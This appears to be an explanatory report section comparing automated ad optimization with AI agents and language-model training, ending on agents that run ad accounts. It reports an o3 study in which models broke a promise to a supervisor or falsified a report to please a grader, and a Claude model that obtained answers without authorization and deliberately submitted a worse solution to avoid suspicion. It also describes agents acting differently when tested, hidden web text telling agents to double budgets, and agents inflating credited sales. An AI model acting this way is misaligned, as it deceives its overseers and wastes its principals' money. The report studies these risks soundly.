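Ali and colleagues warned that advertisers might be legally liable for skewed delivery they knew nothing about. The warning has some basis in the Netherlands, where the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that an employer is responsible when its recruitment software discriminates. Showing a job ad comes before screening applicants, but the employer chooses the software in both cases. The German broadcaster DW raised a similar concern about companies whose ads ran on sanctioned sites.

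So far, though, the authorities in the American and Dutch cases have acted against Meta, not its advertisers. Meta had earlier argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when their ads ran. That claim is hard to defend when an advertiser asks to reach everyone and the software picks the audience. For now, skewed delivery is more likely to hurt the teapot shop's owner in other ways, such as fewer good applicants, an embarrassing screenshot, or the 12 percent that Meta's correction added to the cost of reaching each person.

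### Who finds out

Outsiders with their own data found most of these problems. Race is the clearest example, because Facebook didn't report it and researchers had to use voter records to measure it. Facebook did report gender, and Lambrecht and Tucker took their figures from its ordinary reports, which any employer could have opened. But an employer who sees that 90 percent of the audience for a lumber job is male may conclude that men are more interested. The employer would have to run a second ad, with the same settings and a different job, to see how much the software contributed.

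Outsiders may also have discovered a smaller share of the problems than the public record suggests, because platforms can find a problem and not disclose it. The largest comparison of audiences, Burtch and colleagues' study of A/B tests, came from inside Meta and appeared years after outsiders had raised the problem.

Skewed delivery is much easier to measure than the sales an ad causes. To tell an audience that is 50 percent women from one that is 60 percent women, with the same error rates as the lift test that needed 720,000 people per group, a researcher needs

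(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

people per ad. Imana and colleagues budgeted $20 for each ad, so their 36 pairs cost at most $1,440. The hard part is knowing what to look for.

The teapot shop's owner could afford such a test. They could run the ads for an assistant and a delivery driver at the same time, with the same settings, and compare the audiences by gender the next day. If the assistant ad went mostly to women, the owner couldn't aim it at men but could try another picture. In Ali and colleagues' ads for cosmetics and bodybuilding, the picture changed the audience far more than the words did.

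## How far the advertising record applies to AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or planning a trip. Someone who gives an agent a job is in much the same position as the owner of the teapot shop. Both state a goal, leave the steps to software they can't follow in detail, and judge the work by a result that may not be quite what they wanted. But an agent can do far more than place bids, and the company that makes the agent usually doesn't sell the things the agent buys.

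### Theories of delegation

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this analysis to AI, where rewarding a system more strongly for what its designers can measure may make it worse at the work they can't measure.

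The theory predicts that an optimizer rewarded for credited sales will neglect whatever that measure leaves out. The junk leads, the ads on pirate sites and the lopsided audiences for job ads all fit this prediction. The theory also suggests limiting the optimizer. Haus's first tests give this some support, since manual campaigns caused more sales per dollar than Advantage+. Meta once offered a crude limit of this kind, a cap on the share of a budget that could go to existing customers, but PPC Land reports that the current campaign structure has no equivalent.

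Haus's later tests point to a different remedy. The typical brand earned a higher incremental return when Meta's optimizer bid for the sales that ads were estimated to cause, without anyone restraining the software. Holmström and Milgrom's advice is meant for work that an employer can't measure, and experiments had made these sales measurable, though the experiments cost money. Their theory also assumes that the worker has limited time. An ad optimizer has limited money instead, so the trade-off matters most where two goals draw on the same budget, such as selling to regular customers and selling to new ones. By contrast, keeping teapot ads off pirate sites would probably have reduced sales very little.

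In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it as a means of control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." For example, a click usually suggests some interest in the product, but PPC Land notes a common complaint that campaigns optimized for clicks drift toward older people who click on ads more readily.

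Credited sales have remained a more reliable measure than the popular version of Goodhart's law implies. Last-click conversions still ranked Meta's campaigns in nearly the same order as experiments did, even though Meta's software was already choosing who saw the ads. But that ranking compares whole campaigns, and the measure is probably less reliable within a campaign, where the optimizer makes those choices. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much a measure will worsen, so an owner still has to test it.

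Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the fact that no contract covers every situation. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They conclude that gaps in a stated goal are routine and largely unavoidable, and that closing them requires something outside the goal.

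The August 2026 change to bid targets fits this well. A human media buyer who was getting sales for $5 would hardly start paying more because the owner had set a target of $10. Outside institutions have also filled a few of the gaps, as the theory suggests they must. But the housing settlement came three years after researchers showed that Facebook skewed the audiences for housing ads.

Two of the theory's other ideas fit less well. In standard contract theory, a principal who discovers a better goal may have to pay the agent to accept the change. But in August 2026, Google changed how its own software interpreted the goal, and the advertisers had to adjust. Economists also solve some incomplete contracts by having the principal sell the business to the agent, who then cares about all of its profits. For an AI system, this means rewarding it for the wider results of the work instead of one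 narrow task. A dentist who reports actual patients to Google does this to a small extent. But an owner who reveals exactly what each sale is worth also helps the platform work out how much it can charge.

### What advertising and AI training have in common

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another piece of software) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This has the same four parts as an automated campaign:

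| | Ad campaign | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for value | Credited conversions | The grader's score |
| What the principal can't see | The predictions behind each bid | Much of what leads the model to an answer |
| Expensive check | Lift test | Careful human review, or experiments on copies of the model |
| Cheap measure based on that check | A model trained on past lift tests | A reward model trained on a sample of human judgments |

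Automated advertising most resembles AI agents in how hard it is to tell a good result from a lucky one. A regular customer's purchase looks the same in Meta's report whether or not the ad caused it. Similarly, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that only tries to get a high score from its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while in the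 other's, these preferences are swapped.

Both copies then faced a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

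The 87 percent is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had learned from any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior, even though in those documents OpenAI's leaders no longer wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tried choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 copies at each of four stages. As training went on, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The balance among the other three changed much less. The growth was clear on some kinds of task and doubtful on others. The versions also had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a finished product.

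Like a lift test, this experiment compares two groups that differ in one respect to reveal something that ordinary scores can't show. More training made o3's behavior depend more on the grader, much as better predictions would help the tea-set seller's optimizer find regular customers sooner. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too.

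### Where the comparison fails

An ad optimizer chooses from a short list of actions. It can raise a bid, pick a person or a placement, or combine a headline with a picture. If it goes badly wrong, the advertiser loses its ad budget. Engineers have kept the list short even when they put language models into bidding systems. The model in *HOBA* (2026) reviews each campaign once an hour and proposes limits for other software to follow, but never sets a bid itself. The system restricts those limits to a permitted range.

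*LangBP* (2026) also uses a small language model to revise each campaign's strategy hourly. In a seven-day test on a large shopping platform, it raised the sales value from ads by 3.34 percent and the cost by 1.86 percent. Like Meta's A/B tests, this test lacked a control group that saw no ads.

The list of actions is getting longer, though. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that learned to write ads from the past performance of other ads. Its developers judged it by click rate, but an advertiser may get more clicks from people who were never going to buy. Here ad optimization and AI training are the same process.

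Bidding systems also don't appear to model the people who check on them. The teapot shop's optimizer favors likely buyers because they raise the count, and nothing about that goal would make it behave differently during a lift test. Language models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models took a conflict between user and grader to be a test and gave the answer they expected to look good. The researchers therefore conveyed the grader's preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

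Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish systems that merely pursue a flawed goal from ones that might manipulate people or resist changes to the goal. Ad optimizers are the first kind. The strategic behavior in the advertising record came from people, such as those at Google who kept price increases small enough to pass for noise. Software has now done something comparable. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

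The third difference is that Google and Meta collect the money their optimizers spend, which makes advertising look worse than AI agents in general. Secret price increases and defaults that favor more spending make sense only for a company in that position, so they are poor evidence about an agent whose maker earns nothing from its purchases. A developer that charges by usage may have a milder conflict of interest, since it earns more when an agent takes longer over a job. The tea-set seller's problem, however, doesn't depend on who owns the software. An optimizer run by a charity would also have moved the budget to regular customers if it was set to maximize credited sales.

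Finally, advertisers can try again. A campaign enters thousands of auctions, each mistake costs a few cents, and a shop that loses money in March can change its settings in April. If the owner asks an agent to negotiate the shop's lease, there is only one lease and no control group to compare it with. The owner may not learn that the rent was too high until five years later, when it is too late to avoid paying it.

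AI developers have one advantage over advertisers because they can copy the agent and run the same task again. Meta can't show a shopper an ad and also observe what the same shopper would have done without it. Partly for this reason, and partly because the effects were so large, the promise-breaking test needed only about 300 runs for each result, while the typical retailer's lift test needed 720,000 people per group. But the copies work in an artificial setting, and if a model can detect this and behaves differently as a result, more runs won't correct the error.

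### AI agents that run ad accounts

The shop's owner can now hand the ad account to an AI agent. Ad platforms are opening their systems to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants use outside services. Google released a connection for its ads in October 2025 and Amazon began testing one a month later, but at first both were mainly for reading data. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Meta's tools let agents create and edit campaigns from their launch on 29 April. In July, Meta opened the tools to other developers' apps. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that seven large platforms had official connections by November.

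The agent chooses the budget, the ads and the settings, while Meta's optimizer, Advantage+, still decides whom to show the ads to and what to bid. The owner therefore delegates to the agent, which delegates to the optimizer. This could help the owner, because an agent can search the settings thoroughly enough to find ones the owner has overlooked. When an advertiser asked whether Claude could turn off Meta's automatic changes to ads, a Meta employee replied on LinkedIn that it should be able to.

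An agent can also do harm that a bidding system can't. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) lists creating and changing customer audiences among the things an agent can do. If the owner asks for a higher reported return, the agent could build an audience of past customers and spend the whole budget advertising to them. Credited sales would rise, but the ads would cause very few of them.

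Frequent changes are another risk. After a substantial edit, Meta's optimizer goes through a learning phase that typically lasts 50 conversions. At four sales a day, the teapot shop needs almost two weeks to get through it. An agent that adjusts the budget every Monday would keep the campaign in that phase permanently. An experienced media buyer knows to wait until the phase ends, but PPC Land points out that someone has to tell the agent to do so.

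#### Permissions and approvals

Meta says owners can let an agent read or manage an account, and can withdraw that permission at any time. Jon Loomer's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk* warned that, at launch, advertisers could choose which business an agent had access to, but not which of that business's ad accounts. An agency with 30 clients under one business would have had to expose them all to try the tool on one.

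Meta now has rules for individual ad accounts and product catalogs, so an owner can let an agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or ads. Levitan and Patel suggest starting an account in read-only or approval-required mode and allowing more as confidence grows. That is sensible if the confidence is based on sales the ads caused, but if it is based on the reported return, the agent that spends the most on regular customers will get the widest permissions. Good behavior under tight limits is also weaker evidence for trusting a language model than for trusting a bidding system, because a language model may detect that it is being checked.

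Snap, which owns Snapchat, requires an administrator to approve each agent before staff can authorize it to use their access. It also warns that an agent may pick up instructions from web pages or documents it reads. For example, a web page could contain hidden text telling agents to double an ad budget. Bidding systems don't have this weakness because they don't take instructions from web pages.

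Many owners will try to prevent such things by writing rules into the agent's instructions. The marketing company Elevarus argues that such rules are only suggestions, because a language model sometimes fails to follow them. It recommends limits that the platform enforces, such as Meta's cap on an account's total spending, which no agent can override. If the shop sets that cap at $1,500 a month, the agent can't spend $15,000, but it can still waste the full $1,500.

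Human approval needs the same kind of enforcement. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) reports that an executive at the ad-buying company WPP Media said people should be involved in every task. Brinsa asks whether the software actually stops when nobody has approved a change. According to MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026), marketers are happy to let AI analyze results but much less comfortable letting it change budgets and bids unsupervised.

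Meta keeps an activity log of changes to each account, and Meta's *Ads MCP Server* says agents can read it. An owner who finds that the budget doubled on Tuesday can look up the change there. To judge whether the change was a good idea, the owner also needs to know why the agent made it, and asking the agent produces only the agent's own explanation.

At first, there was some confusion about whether agents were allowed. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More* reports that less than two months before the launch, advertisers were describing unexplained account bans, presumably for connecting unapproved AI tools.

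#### Evidence on results

Most of the evidence so far concerns speed. *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a six-person wine agency built a Google Search campaign in two hours instead of 14. Another company told Meta that an agent had found all 270 ads in an account in 2.4 seconds. Saving 12 hours helps a small agency a lot, but neither figure measures whether the ads sold more.

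The article's title also points to a new conflict of interest. OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT, and advertisers can use ChatGPT to manage campaigns elsewhere. An owner who asks ChatGPT how to divide a budget between Meta and ChatGPT is getting advice from a seller, as with Google's recommendations. The owner would have trouble noticing if ChatGPT favored its own ads, though this isn't evidence that it does.

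The best test of accuracy covers analysis, not spending. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 225 real requests from advertisers on a platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. Claude Opus 4.7, the best overall, answered 76.9 percent correctly on the first try. It got nearly all the simple lookups right but only 61.4 percent of the questions that required combining several facts and making a judgment. Newer models would probably do better. The kinds of mistakes still matter, because agents often chose the wrong date range or attribution window and then produced a plausible answer.

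A live experiment comes closer to measuring results. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by pairs of people with ads made by a person and an AI agent. The researchers ran the ads on X for 20 days, got about 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, and found no overall difference in performance. The experiment covered making ads but not running an ad account.

Meta's tools also let agents set up lift tests, which could make experiments practical for more advertisers. Home Depot needed several departments and a consultancy for its shut-off test. An agent could do much of that work for a small shop, but it can't reduce the number of customers the test requires. The agent would also be helping to evaluate its own campaign, and a wrong date range would spoil a lift test just as it spoiled answers in AD-Bench. An owner can reduce both risks by setting the test's dates, groups and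 measure of success before the agent starts, and by checking the result against the shop's own sales records.
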